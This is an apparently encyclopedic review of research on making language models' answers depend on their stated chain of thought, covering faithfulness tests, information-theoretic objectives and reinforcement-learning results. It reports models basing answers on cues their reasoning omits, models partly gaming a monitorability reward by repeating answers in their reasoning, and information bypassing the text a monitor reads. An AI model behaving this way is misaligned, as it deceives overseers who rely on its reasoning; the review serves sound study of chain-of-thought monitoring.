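# Training language models so their answers depend on their stated reasoning

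## What it means for an answer to depend on stated reasoning

A chain of thought is the text that a language model writes between a question and its final answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) introduced chain-of-thought prompting as a way to get more correct answers, especially on problems that take several steps. People now also read the text as a record of how the model reached its answer. Safety researchers want to use it to monitor models, and users want to use it to judge whether to rely on what a model tells them. Both uses assume that the answer depends on the text, but experiments since 2023 have shown that it often does not. A model can get its answer directly from the question and write steps that have no effect on it. Several research groups now use fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to make the answer depend on the stated reasoning.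 Researchers define this dependence in several ways, and whether the training succeeds depends on the definition used.

In one word problem from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school arithmetic questions, Jessie has 20 dollars and buys four packs of crayons at 2 dollars each, and the model must work out how much she has left. A model writes that the crayons cost 8 dollars and that 20 - 8 = 12, and it answers 12. In *Inducing Faithfulness in Structured Reasoning via Counterfactual Sensitivity*, Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2025) changed the last step to "20 + 8 = 12" and had the model answer again. A model with ordinary fine-tuning still answered 12, while one they had trained to respond to such edits answered 28.

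The example doesn't clearly show that the ordinary model ignored the step, as Akter and colleagues conclude. The edited line still ends in 12, so a model would give that answer whether it copied the last number in its reasoning or solved the problem again from the question. The trained model answered 28, which appears nowhere in the edited text, so it must have redone the sum. If the edit changed the result instead, as in "20 - 8 = 15", a model that copies would answer 15 and a model that solves the question again would answer 12.

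### Two routes from question to answer

Language models generate text from left to right, and each new word can draw on everything before it, so the answer can draw on both the question and the reasoning. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) therefore distinguishes two routes to the answer. On the mediated route, the question shapes the reasoning, which shapes the answer. On the direct route, information passes from the question to the answer without going through the reasoning text. "Question" here covers the whole prompt, including any remark by the user that suggests an answer. The paper's motivating case is a prompt with a misleading hint, where the hint changes the answer but the reasoning stays nearly the same and never mentions the hint.

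Researchers can test which route is at work by changing either the question or the reasoning, holding the other fixed, and checking whether the answer changes. In *Correlation or Causation*, Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) replaced the reasoning with random reasoning and, separately, added a sentence to the instruction that proposed a wrong answer. They sort the results into four structures. In a causal chain, which they consider ideal, only the reasoning affects the answer. In a common cause structure, only the instruction does. It produces both the reasoning and the answer, so the reasoning merely explains an answer the model would have given anyway. In full connection, both affect the answer. In isolation, neither does, which resembles recall from memory.

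GPT-4, now an old model, showed different causal structures on similar tasks. On multiplication, random reasoning cut its accuracy from 82% to 4% and the wrong suggestion did not lower it, so the task counted as a causal chain. On addition, random reasoning made almost no difference (99.4% against 99.8%), while the suggestion lowered accuracy to 83%, so the task counted as a common cause. These labels depend only on whether an effect is statistically significant, so they can hide large differences in its size. Logic problems from the ProofWriter set also counted as a causal chain, though random reasoning lowered accuracy only from 71% to 63%.

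*Post hoc reasoning in chain of thought*, a LessWrong forum post, relays an argument by the blogger nostalgebraist that a pure chain from question through reasoning to answer is neither necessary nor sufficient for honest reasoning. It is not sufficient because a model could carry the answer in its choice of words rather than in their meaning, and the answer would then pass through the text without a reader noticing. A model could also reason honestly without such a chain, if it computed the answer internally by exactly the steps it writes down but never used the written copy.

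### Necessity, sufficiency and completeness

Jia and colleagues break dependence down into three properties, which they also state in terms of information theory. Reasoning is *necessary* if changing it changes the answer. It is *sufficient* if it alone determines the answer. It is *complete* if, given the reasoning, the question adds almost no information about the answer. Only an experiment can establish necessity, since reasoning can agree with an answer without having caused it.

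Suppose a question asks how much of Jessie's 20 dollars is left after she buys four packs of crayons at 2 dollars each. The model writes only that the four packs cost 8 dollars, and then answers 12. If changing the 8 to a 6 changes the answer to 14, the reasoning is necessary. It is neither sufficient nor complete, because the 20 dollars appear only in the question and nobody could work out the answer from the reasoning alone.

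Reasoning can be complete even when the answer does not depend on it. If a model picks one of four options at random, regardless of the question and what it has written, its reasoning is complete because knowing the question does not help predict the answer once the reasoning is known. But the reasoning does not help predict the answer either, and editing it has no effect.

Jia and colleagues call the three properties logically independent, but strict sufficiency implies completeness, because the question can add nothing once the reasoning fixes the answer. In practice, reasoning can score as sufficient without being complete, because Jia and colleagues measure sufficiency by how certain a separate model is of the answer when given the reasoning. Suppose the steps lead plainly to 12, but the user has remarked that the answer is 15, and the model answers 15 no matter how the steps are changed.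 The separate model is certain of 12, so the reasoning scores as sufficient. It is not complete, since only the prompt contains the remark that produced 15, and it is not necessary. A more ordinary failure is a full, correct solution ending in 12 from a model that would answer 12 even with the solution deleted. That reasoning is sufficient and complete but not necessary.

### Faithfulness, accuracy and plausibility

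Faithfulness is the degree to which the stated reasoning reflects what produced the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished it from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation unrelated to how the model made the prediction. They argued that a faithfulness test should not use human judgements of how good an explanation looks, because people who could tell how the model reasons would not need the explanation. It should not use labels of the correct answer either, because a wrong prediction needs explaining as much as a right one. They also argued that every explanation simplifies and that a determined critic will always find a counterexample, so researchers should treat faithfulness as a matter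 of degree.

An answer can depend on the stated reasoning whether or not that reasoning is correct. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* examines 50 chains of thought that led LaMDA, a model with 137 billion parameters, to correct answers on GSM8K. Seven had flaws, and in one of those the model reached the right answer by chance. When flawed steps precede a right answer, the model may not have used the steps, or it may have used them and the errors cancelled out. A reader cannot tell which from the text. A model that follows a wrong step to a wrong answer shows the dependence that the training methods aim for, so stronger dependence can reduce accuracy when the reasoning is poor.

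Nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, describes every faithfulness test as a proxy with its own assumptions, and the proxies do not always agree. Jia and Mu (2026) therefore limit their claims in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*. Their experiments measure whether the stated reasoning drives the answer, not whether it reflects the model's internal computation.

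### The basic tests

Four of the standard tests come from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which studied a 175-billion-parameter assistant on eight multiple-choice tasks. Researchers still use all four, for example in *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026).

Lanham and colleagues cut off the model's reasoning after each sentence, starting from no reasoning at all, and had the model answer from what was left. If adding more sentences no longer changes the answer, the model had settled on it before writing them. The reasoning changed the final answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. Gains in accuracy didn't reliably predict how much answers depended on the reasoning. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, the reasoning raised accuracy by only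 one percentage point, yet answers depended on it more than on any other set except AQuA.

A longer text gives a model more computation before it answers, and this alone might improve the answer. Lanham and colleagues replaced the reasoning with strings of dots and found no gain in accuracy, which counts against that explanation for the model they tested. *Investigating Faithfulness in Large Audio Language Models* (2025) uses "lorem ipsum" filler to test whether the reasoning is necessary, by checking whether the answer stays the same. Paraphrasing tests whether the exact wording carries information that readers miss. Another model rewords the reasoning, and if accuracy holds up, as it did in Lanham and colleagues' 2023 study, the wording probably wasn't carrying such information.

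**Inserting a mistake.** A second model writes a wrong version of one sentence in the reasoning, and the tested model continues from there. In one of Lanham and colleagues' problems, 30% of a population owns a television and 24% of those owners have at least four, so 7.2% of the population owns at least four. When the second model changed the 24% to 20%, the tested model calculated 6%, which was not among the answer options, and then chose 4.67%.

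An unchanged answer is harder to interpret. The mistake may have had no effect, or the model may have detected and corrected it, which requires using the text. Jia and Mu count these outcomes separately. For the model Gemma-2-9B on GSM8K, 94.5% of continuations reached the right answer without comment, 1.6% openly corrected the mistake and 3.9% followed it to a wrong answer. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of harder reasoning tasks, 40.9% followed it. The share that followed the mistake is more reliable than the split between the other two outcomes. When Jia and Mu had a judging model sort the other continuations again under four differently worded instructions, the share labelled silent ranged from 4% to 89%. However, human annotators found fewer followed mistakes on BIG-Bench Hard than the automatic labels had, 24% against 44% in a random sample. On GSM8K they found none.

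The model also keeps writing after the edit, so it can restate the correct value in the new text and answer from that. A correct answer then shows that the altered step was not decisive, but the rest of the reasoning may still have influenced the answer.

In older experiments on addition problems, Lanham and colleagues found that the reasoning changed the answer less often when the sums were easier or the model was larger. A training method may therefore appear to raise dependence partly because the questions were harder or the model was weaker, unless the comparison holds question difficulty and model capability constant.

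**Swapping the reasoning or the question.** Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*, start from the question whether Poseidon is similar to the god Vulcan, with reasoning that stresses how the two differ. They then make a second pair in which Neptune replaces Vulcan and the reasoning stresses what the gods have in common. Keeping the Vulcan question and swapping in the Neptune reasoning gives the *indirect effect*, the influence that runs through the reasoning. Keeping the Vulcan reasoning and swapping in the Neptune question gives the *direct effect*. Write Y₀₀ for the outcome with the original question and reasoning, Y₀₁ for the outcome with only the reasoning swapped, and Y₁₀ for the outcome with only the question swapped. Then:

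- indirect effect = average of (Y₀₀ − Y₀₁)
- direct effect = average of (Y₀₀ − Y₁₀)

Paul and colleagues call the indirect effect "natural" when the tested model wrote the reasoning itself, and "controlled" when GPT-4 supplied it, as it did for the smaller models. They score outcomes by accuracy, so they miss switches from one wrong answer to another. Jacovi and Goldberg had already pointed out this problem with correct-answer labels. When given counterfactual reasoning, GPT-4 changed its own answer only 30% of the time. Keeping the original answer may be reasonable in some cases, since reasoning about Neptune, for example, is little help with a question about Vulcan.

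**Adding a cue.** The experimenter adds a cue to the prompt and lets the model write its own reasoning. As *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) recounts, Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Chen and colleagues (2025) used this method to show that models frequently base answers on a cue their reasoning never mentions. The cue may be a user's tentative opinion, as in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026), or a professor's, as in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026). The usual score, which *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) defines formally, covers only questions where adding the cue changes the model's answer to the cued one. It is the share of those answers whose explanation credits the cue. If a cue switches 40 out of 100 answers to the cued one and the reasoning credits it in 10 of those 40, the score is 25%.

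This assumes that the cue caused the flip. Most models choose their words with some randomness, so a single switch can be chance, and *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* therefore samples each question 200 to 500 times with the cue and the same number of times without it. Sun cites work in which a model's stated reasoning may leave out the cue because it is incomplete, not because it is unfaithful. A model can also mention the professor and still take its answer straight from the prompt, so mentioning the cue does not show that the stated reasoning was necessary for the answer.

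**Predicting the answer to a changed question.** A reader, usually a second model called a simulator, sees the first model's reasoning and predicts how that model will answer a changed question. If Jessie now buys five packs, reasoning that multiplies packs by price and subtracts the result from 20 leads the simulator to predict 10. The prediction fails if the model actually repeats whatever the user suggests. A capable simulator can often solve the new question unaided, so the test measures how much better it predicts with the reasoning than without it. Paul and colleagues compute a simpler version on the original question, subtracting the simulator's accuracy with the question alone from its accuracy with both question and reasoning. A high score means that the reasoning helps predict the model's behaviour, whether or not the model used it.

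### The kinds of training

*Supervised fine-tuning* adjusts a trained model to give higher probability to example texts, such as questions followed by worked solutions and answers. Because each example includes the question, the model can learn to produce the answer from the question without using the solution.

*Preference training* makes the better of two outputs more probable relative to the worse. Paul and colleagues use direct preference optimization (DPO), a variant that needs no separate scoring model, to train a language model to favour correct reasoning over counterfactual reasoning.

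*Reinforcement learning* has the model write its own reasoning and answers, scores them, and makes high-scoring outputs more likely. In outcome-only reinforcement learning, often called RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), the score is based only on a check of the final answer, not on the reasoning text.

*Distillation* trains a smaller student model on the output of a larger teacher, usually by supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's rationales and answers. The student can learn to answer directly from the question without using the rationale. *SCOTT* (2023) counters this by also training the student to give a wrong answer when the rationale leads to one.

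## Theory: what a training objective can and cannot enforce

A model that reasons before it answers produces two texts in order, and its behaviour splits into two matching probabilities. Write Q for the question, R for the reasoning and A for the answer. Then:

p(R, A | Q) = p(R | Q) × p(A | Q, R)

The first factor, p(R | Q), is the probability that the model writes this reasoning after this question. The second, p(A | Q, R), is the probability that it gives this answer after both. *CASE* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) calls a model faithful if the second factor doesn't depend on the question, so that p(A | Q, R) = p(A | R). The question can then affect the answer only through the reasoning.

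Wang, Yao and colleagues advise against training the second factor without the question from the start. The training data specify the right answer, but many different pieces of reasoning can lead to it, so a model trained to make the reasoning alone determine the answer may learn to write reasoning that just gives the answer away.

Massoli, Kuzmin and Behboodi (2026), in *Reasoning as Compression*, accept the direct route from question to answer and use it to shorten the reasoning. They train models to write only what the question does not already supply. Reasoning that omits Jessie's 20 dollars because the question already states it is efficient by their standard but incomplete by that of Jia and colleagues.

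### Three information targets and their bounds

Entropy, written H(A), measures how uncertain the answer A is. Entropy is zero when an outcome is certain and ln 2, about 0.69, for a fair coin flip. H(A | R) is the average uncertainty about the answer that remains after reading the reasoning R. Mutual information, I(R; A) = H(A) − H(A | R), is how much reading the reasoning reduces this uncertainty on average. I(R; A | Q) is the same quantity for a reader who already knows the question Q.

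Wang, Yao and colleagues set three targets:

- raise I(R; A), so that the reasoning predicts the answer;
- raise I(R; A | Q), so that different reasoning about the same question goes with different answers;
- lower I(A; Q | R), so that the question adds little once the reasoning is known.

Raising I(R; A) corresponds to sufficiency and lowering I(A; Q | R) to completeness. Raising I(R; A | Q) comes closest to necessity.

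Nobody can compute these quantities exactly for long texts, so the paper ties each to a loss that training can reduce. The loss on an example is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the example's answer. It is 0 if the model was certain and right, and ln 2 if it gave the answer a probability of one half. No predictor's average loss can fall below the uncertainty that really remains. If a model that sees only the reasoning has average loss L, then H(A | R) is at most L, which gives the first bound:

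I(R; A) ≥ H(A) − L

The second bound has the same form. If a model that sees both the question and the reasoning has average loss L′, then I(R; A | Q) ≥ H(A | Q) − L′.

Wang, Yao and colleagues describe reducing these losses as maximizing lower bounds on the information. In supervised fine-tuning, however, the examples are fixed, so the information in them is fixed too, and training only makes the model a better predictor. A low L means that the model can answer from the reasoning when the question is missing, but it does not constrain what the model does when the question is present.

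I(A; Q | R) has an upper bound. It is at most the average difference between the answer probabilities under two questions that could both go with the same reasoning, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the probabilities match. The true probabilities are unknown, so training uses a substitute loss that teaches the model to give the same answer whether or not the question contains a misleading cue. This covers only the kinds of alteration in the training data. I(A; Q | R) can also be zero for a model that reads the question and ignores the reasoning. If the reasoning repeats the whole question, only one question fits it, so the question adds no further information about the answer.

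### When transcripts cannot show what the model reads

Suppose a shop is open in half of all prompts (Q) and closed in the other half. The reasoning (R) always repeats this fact correctly, and the answer (A) is "yes" or "no" to whether Jessie can buy crayons there. A model would reach zero loss whether it took its answer from the prompt, the reasoning or a mixture of the two. Even if the model never uses its reasoning, the mutual information I(R; A) is ln 2, the highest possible value, and I(A; Q | R) is zero, the lowest. I(R; A | Q) is zero whichever text the model uses, because the prompt alone determines the answer.

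Now suppose the training data pairs each prompt equally often with two pieces of reasoning. One says that the shop is open and ends in "yes", and the other says that it is closed and ends in "no". A model that ignores the reasoning must give "yes" the same probability p in both cases. Its average loss is −½ ln p − ½ ln(1 − p), which has a minimum of ln 2 at p = ½. A model that reads the reasoning can still reach zero loss. The added examples raise H(A | Q) from zero to ln 2, so by the second bound, a low loss now requires the model to use the reasoning.

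The penalty for ignoring the reasoning shrinks if altered reasoning is rare. With one altered example in ten, a model that ignores the reasoning can bring its loss down to about 0.33. The penalty also applies only to ignoring the reasoning completely, so a model that copies the conclusion from the last line and skips everything above it is not penalized.

Without such pairs, the training process determines which text the model learns to use. In *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026) trained very small models on chains of arithmetic modulo 97, such as 2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96. When every chain was consistent, the models learned to calculate the answer from the middle step, and changing that step changed the answer. They attribute this to a preference for simple rules, since calculating the answer takes one operation from the middle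 step but two from the prompt. When they made the prompt harder, the models kept using the middle step at higher levels of noise.

The noise consisted of random numbers substituted into the prompt or the middle step, with the answer unchanged. When noise in the middle step exceeded a threshold, the models learned to skip that step. In one run, with 1% noise in the prompt and 10% in the step, the model first answered from the step, then from both, and finally from the prompt alone. Counterfactual pairs have the opposite effect because their answers change along with the reasoning. Flawed reasoning next to a correct answer teaches a model to disregard its reasoning, and a data filter that checks only final answers does not remove such examples. The exact thresholds probably do not carry over to large models.

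### When the model writes its own reasoning

In reinforcement learning the model generates the reasoning, so training can change the information itself. The effect depends on what "answer" means. Massoli and colleagues use the correct answer, so H(A | Q) is a property of the dataset, and raising I(R; A | Q) amounts to making the correct answer more likely given the question and the reasoning. Their objective combines the correctness reward of outcome-only reinforcement learning with a penalty on long or surprising text. The correctness reward does not compare the model's answer with what it would have answered without its reasoning, so it cannot enforce dependence.

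Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, use the model's own output instead. The model makes 16 attempts at a prompt, and each output earns a score:

ln p(A | Q, R) − ln [average of p(A | Q, R′) over the reasoning R′ from all 16 attempts]

The score is high when an output is likely after its own reasoning and unlikely after the reasoning from other attempts. Because the question is the same for every attempt, any difference in likelihood must come from the reasoning text. If half the attempts conclude 12 and half conclude 15, each with certainty, every attempt scores ln 2. If all 16 conclude 12, every attempt scores zero, even if each answer depends entirely on its reasoning. This reward therefore does not encourage a model to use its reasoning on short-answer questions that it always answers the same way.

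### Reasoning that only states the answer

Suppose the reasoning is the single line "The answer is 12." The line predicts the answer perfectly, the question gives no further information about the answer, and a model that copies from the line will answer 15 if someone changes the 12 to 15. The line meets all three targets, although the model did the arithmetic before writing anything. Training on these targets therefore cannot rule out such reasoning, and tests based on the same quantities will not detect it.

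Anwar and colleagues measured how often the complete output appeared in the reasoning of models trained with their score. On coding problems, it never did. On mathematics problems, it appeared in 76% of cases, compared with 84% for a model trained only on true correctness. The third task was translating mathematical statements into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and the share rose from 0% in the comparison model to 53%. They interpret this as drafting. The copied text typically began a little over halfway through the reasoning, and the model sometimes revised it. This interpretation is plausible, but the score rewards pointless copies as well as drafts.

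Anwar and colleagues also trained a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, on science questions with prompts that described the reward. When the prompt explained the score and how to exploit it, 26% of the reasoning texts stated the answer at least twice, against 2% for a model trained with the same prompt but without the score. With a simpler hint, that the grader rewarded reasoning which made the answer predictable, the rate was 55%, against 4% with no hint. A judging model labelled only about 1% of the attempts as deliberate gaming, and Anwar and colleagues conclude that current models do not generally exploit the score. However, the copying rates suggest that a model will move some way towards exploiting the score when its prompt describes the reward.

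Mutual information also doesn't measure which features of the output the reasoning reveals. Anwar and colleagues prove that reasoning can be informative about an output and still be useless for detecting a particular kind of misbehaviour. For example, reasoning about a program might predict its variable names and layout but not whether the program cheats on the tests.

### Question information in hidden states

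At each position in a text, a language model computes hidden states, lists of numbers that later positions can read. Wang, Yao and colleagues supplement training with a mask that stops the answer positions from reading the question positions. They prove that, once the hidden states at the reasoning positions are fixed, the masked model's answer does not depend directly on the question. But the reasoning positions can still read the question, so their hidden states can contain facts that the written reasoning omits. The proof therefore does not establish p(A | Q, R) = p(A | R) when R is the written reasoning that a person reads.

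Such leakage occurs in practice. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) studied models that answer questions about images and found that blocking the final position from reading the question lowered accuracy only from 59% to 53%. The question's content still reached that position through the hidden states of the words in between. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) describes a more direct test that copies a hidden state from a reasoning position into a run where the model answers immediately. According to *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), this technique can recover the correct answer even when the written reasoning ends in a wrong one.

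Information in these hidden states bypasses the text that a monitor reads, so the mask falls short of its objective, although Wang, Yao and colleagues count such information as having passed through the reasoning. The mask can also make measurements misleading. One of Jia and colleagues' completeness scores compares a model's answers with and without a similar mask, but question information that travels through the hidden states reaches the answer in both conditions. A separate predictor that receives only the written words avoids this problem.

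### Redundant steps

A solution may calculate 12 and then check it by another method. If an experimenter corrupts the first calculation, the model can still take 12 from the check, so the first calculation looks unused. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) acknowledges that its own test, which removes single steps, has this limit.

*Can Aha Moments be Fake?* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by measuring the effect of each step twice. The researchers alter the numbers in the step once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too. A check that makes no difference in the first case may bring the model's answer back to 12 in the second, which shows that the model can use it. Their score averages the two effects. Even so, more than 30% of the steps that Kimi-K2.6 wrote for problems from the MATH dataset had almost no effect on its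 confidence in the answer, so this kind of redundancy does not explain every unused step.

Redundancy is mostly a problem for measuring whether the answer depends on the reasoning. Stating a result twice does not reduce the information that the reasoning as a whole carries about the answer. Redundancy becomes a problem for the objective when training alters a single step and rewards a changed answer, because this penalizes the model for having checked its work.

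### Following a mistake or correcting it

Counterfactual pairs train a model to give a wrong answer after wrong reasoning. They penalize a model that notices the mistake and answers correctly, even though it used the text. Training for correct answers rewards that same response. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, Jia and Mu found that Llama-3.1-8B followed an inserted mistake to a wrong answer in 63% of cases and Gemma-2-9B in 22%. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned from a model trained by reinforcement learning, did so in 3%, although its sample included only longer solutions.

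Whether the two aims conflict depends on where the model makes the correction. If it writes "that should be 8, not 6" and continues from there, the correction is part of R, and an answer based on it depends on the reasoning. Training on p(A | Q, R) alone need not discourage such corrections. Wang, Yao and colleagues compute no loss on the altered reasoning, so the model does not learn to write mistakes. A test that counts every unchanged answer as a sign that the model ignored its reasoning would be wrong in this case.

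Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, score such cases differently. They insert a misleading step, such as one that relabels the answer options, and give the model credit if it either follows the step to the matching new conclusion or openly rejects the step and keeps its old conclusion. Six models earned credit in 46% to 58% of cases on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Using this rule in training would require a judge to decide what counts as openly rejecting a step, and a model could learn to write the phrases the judge looks for.

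Silent correction, in which a model rejects its finished reasoning when it answers, conflicts with the training objective. The model usually has to compare the reasoning with the question, which requires the direct route from question to answer that these methods try to block. Wang, Alazali and Zhong observed a form of this comparison in their small models. Partway through some training runs, when the prompt contradicted the middle step, the model spread its probability almost evenly over all 97 possible answers. On a counterfactual pair, that response would give a loss of about ln 97, or 4.6, so training on such pairs would push the model to stop making the comparison.

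## Reinforcement learning with and without a reward for using the reasoning

A reward for correct answers cannot enforce dependence on the reasoning, but it might produce it as a side effect. If a model can solve a problem only by writing out the steps, rewarding correct answers also rewards useful steps. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested how often this happens. They trained small models on 40 kinds of puzzle and measured dependence before and after training. They then tried two remedies: fine-tuning the model on good reasoning before reinforcement learning, and adding an extra reward for using the reasoning.

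### Causal importance and sufficiency

Their first measure, Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR), refines the truncation test of Lanham and colleagues. They cut the reasoning after each token (a word or piece of a word), make the model answer at once, and record the probability of the answer it originally gave. Write p_k for that probability after the first k tokens and p_T for the probability after all T tokens. Then:

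CIR = average over k of JS(p_k, p_T)

JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Each distribution here has only two outcomes, the original answer and anything else. JS is the average of the two distributions' Kullback-Leibler divergences from their midpoint. In bits, it ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outcomes in common.

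Suppose the model gives Jessie's answer, 12, a probability of 0.2 after the first sentence of its reasoning and 0.9 after all of it. The midpoint is 0.55, so:

- truncated reasoning: 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.55) + 0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.45) ≈ 0.37
- full reasoning: 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.55) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.45) ≈ 0.42

The average is about 0.40 bits. If half the cuts gave 0.2 and the other half gave 0.9, the CIR of the whole text would be 0.20.

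CIR averages over every cut, so it depends on when the answer becomes likely as well as on whether the reasoning matters. If a model works out the answer, 12, in its first two lines and then checks it for twenty more, its score will be close to zero, even if the model could not have answered without those two lines.

Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR) uses a second model, GPT-4o-mini, as a verifier. The researchers delete every mention of the answer from the reasoning and prompt the verifier to follow the remaining steps to a conclusion, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if the verifier gives the same answer both times and 0 otherwise.

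Despite its name, SR is closer to what Jia and colleagues call completeness, since it tests whether the question adds anything. Yu and colleagues call it permissive because a text can score 1 with some steps missing. A high score also does not show that the model used its reasoning.

### Outcome-only training on 40 tasks

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-3B, an instruction-tuned model with 3 billion parameters that had not yet been trained to reason with reinforcement learning. The tasks came from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles that a program can score, and the researchers mostly picked tasks the model sometimes solved. For each task, they trained the model on 20,000 examples and allowed up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning.

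CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR on 17. On 18 tasks CIR ended below 0.1, which means cutting the reasoning short hardly changed the answer. CIR tended to stay low on tasks where it started low. On one task that requires a series of operations on a matrix, accuracy rose while the reasoning shrank to a general plan with no intermediate matrices. By the end of its training on the number puzzle futoshiki, a different model, Llama-3.2-3B, was writing "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from its instructions.

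A control experiment helps explain these results. Yu and colleagues trained the same model to answer directly, without reasoning. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the model trained to reason was, on average, about 5 points less accurate than the one trained to answer directly. On the other tasks it was 18 points more accurate. So the model mostly stopped using its reasoning where reasoning did not help. That is a reasonable way to solve puzzles, but the model still writes out reasoning, which will mislead anyone who reads it as an explanation of how the model reached its answer.

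CIR and SR both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points, though they also rose on the hardest problems in the MATH dataset, where accuracy improved by 45 points, from 11% to 56%. On those problems, CIR rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. A model with 1.5 billion parameters ended with low CIR and SR on most tasks, while SR generally rose for a model with 7 billion.

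### Expert traces before reinforcement learning

A model that rarely writes useful reasoning gives reinforcement learning little to reinforce. To test this explanation, Yu and colleagues took eight tasks on which both measures had ended near zero and had a stronger model, o3-mini, write out solutions as if teaching a student. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on the reasoning in these solutions, leaving out the final answers, and then ran the same reinforcement learning as before. These are the approximate scores at the end of training:

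| Expert traces | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Without expert traces, accuracy levelled off at about 30%. With the larger sets it reached roughly 50% to 63%.

Two examples can hardly teach a model to solve matrix puzzles. They probably show it the habit of writing down each intermediate result, which reinforcement learning then strengthens because it helps. The larger sets may also teach methods that the model lacked. If so, part of the rise in CIR happens for the same reason as on the MATH problems, which is that the model can now solve problems by writing out its reasoning that it could not solve before.

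### Adding a reward for using the reasoning

Expert traces require a stronger model to write them. The other remedy changes the reward instead:

reward = correctness + α × SR, or reward = correctness + β × CIR

To save computation, the researchers estimated CIR from ten cuts rather than a cut at every token. Weights of 1 worked best. Each reward raised its own measure and generally raised the other too, including under a stricter version of SR that removes restatements of the question.

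Final accuracy stayed close to what outcome-only training achieved. In one comparison the outcome-only model seemed to finish slightly ahead, so Yu and colleagues repeated the CIR training three more times with a weight of 0.8. The final accuracies were about equal, though the outcome-only model improved faster early on. They did not repeat the SR training because of the cost of calling the verifier, so the evidence that SR does not reduce accuracy is weaker. On tasks where the starting model almost never succeeded, neither reward reliably improved accuracy.

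The CIR reward is higher when the answer becomes likely late in the text, so a model can earn it by doing necessary work in writing, but also by merely leaving the decisive step until the end. According to a judging model, the texts contained more concrete steps and explicit calculations after training with either reward, which suggests that the trained model was doing at least some of the work in writing. The wording also became less varied.

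A different way of combining the two goals failed. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) describes models that were trained to answer questions about images and rewarded only when the answer was correct and the reasoning was consistent with it. Training collapsed, with the models relying on shortcuts, and the researchers conclude that such a reward needs a starting model that can already tell valid reasoning from invalid. An all-or-nothing reward gives a weak model very little to learn from, whereas the sum that Yu and colleagues used rewards correct answers and informative reasoning separately.

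### Planted errors

Other groups have studied outcome-only reinforcement learning with different tests, and some of their conclusions seem to contradict each other. Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, started a model's reasoning with a flawed argument for a wrong answer and let the model continue. They did this for 7,186 problems in seven areas, including mathematics, code and law. A model passes on a problem if it meets two conditions:

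- *Stance consistency*: the reasoning and the answer support the same conclusion, or the model points to a specific reason for changing its mind. This must hold both with and without the planted argument.
- *Causal influence*: the planted argument changes the conclusion of the model's own reasoning or its final answer.

In published versions of two model families, adding outcome-only reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning coincided with a drop in the pass rate, from 60% to 46% for MiMo-7B and from 61% to 51% for Olmo-3-7B. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* describes these results as a loss of 10 to 14 points from standard reinforcement learning. That description is too broad, because reinforcement learning without the fine-tuning stage left MiMo-7B's rate almost unchanged, at 58.7% compared with 59.3% for the base model.

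The fall also may not mean that the models relied less on their reasoning. Across the twelve models in the main survey, most failures came from an inconsistent stance after the planted argument, often because the model moved to another conclusion without saying what was wrong. Fewer came from a lack of causal influence. The causal influence condition even fails a model that points out the planted error and returns to its original answer, since neither conclusion has changed. Reinforcement learning that makes a model better at catching mistakes could therefore lower its score.

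Han and colleagues blame the reward, which scores correct answers and proper format but not coherence. As evidence, they applied a common reward for step-by-step formatting to outputs from four models. Consistent outputs averaged 0.63 and inconsistent ones 0.67. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) likewise reports that outcome-only training made reasoning worse in small models even when the answers were right. However, it defines faithful reasoning as reasoning that the source document supports, which is separate from whether the answer depends on the reasoning.

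### Random reasoning and wrong suggestions

Fu and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics problems with outcome-only reinforcement learning and applied their two tests, random reasoning and a wrong suggestion in the prompt. After training, four of the six tasks had the ideal causal chain, in which only the reasoning affects the answer, compared with one before. Three of those four were logic tasks, although all the training problems were mathematical.

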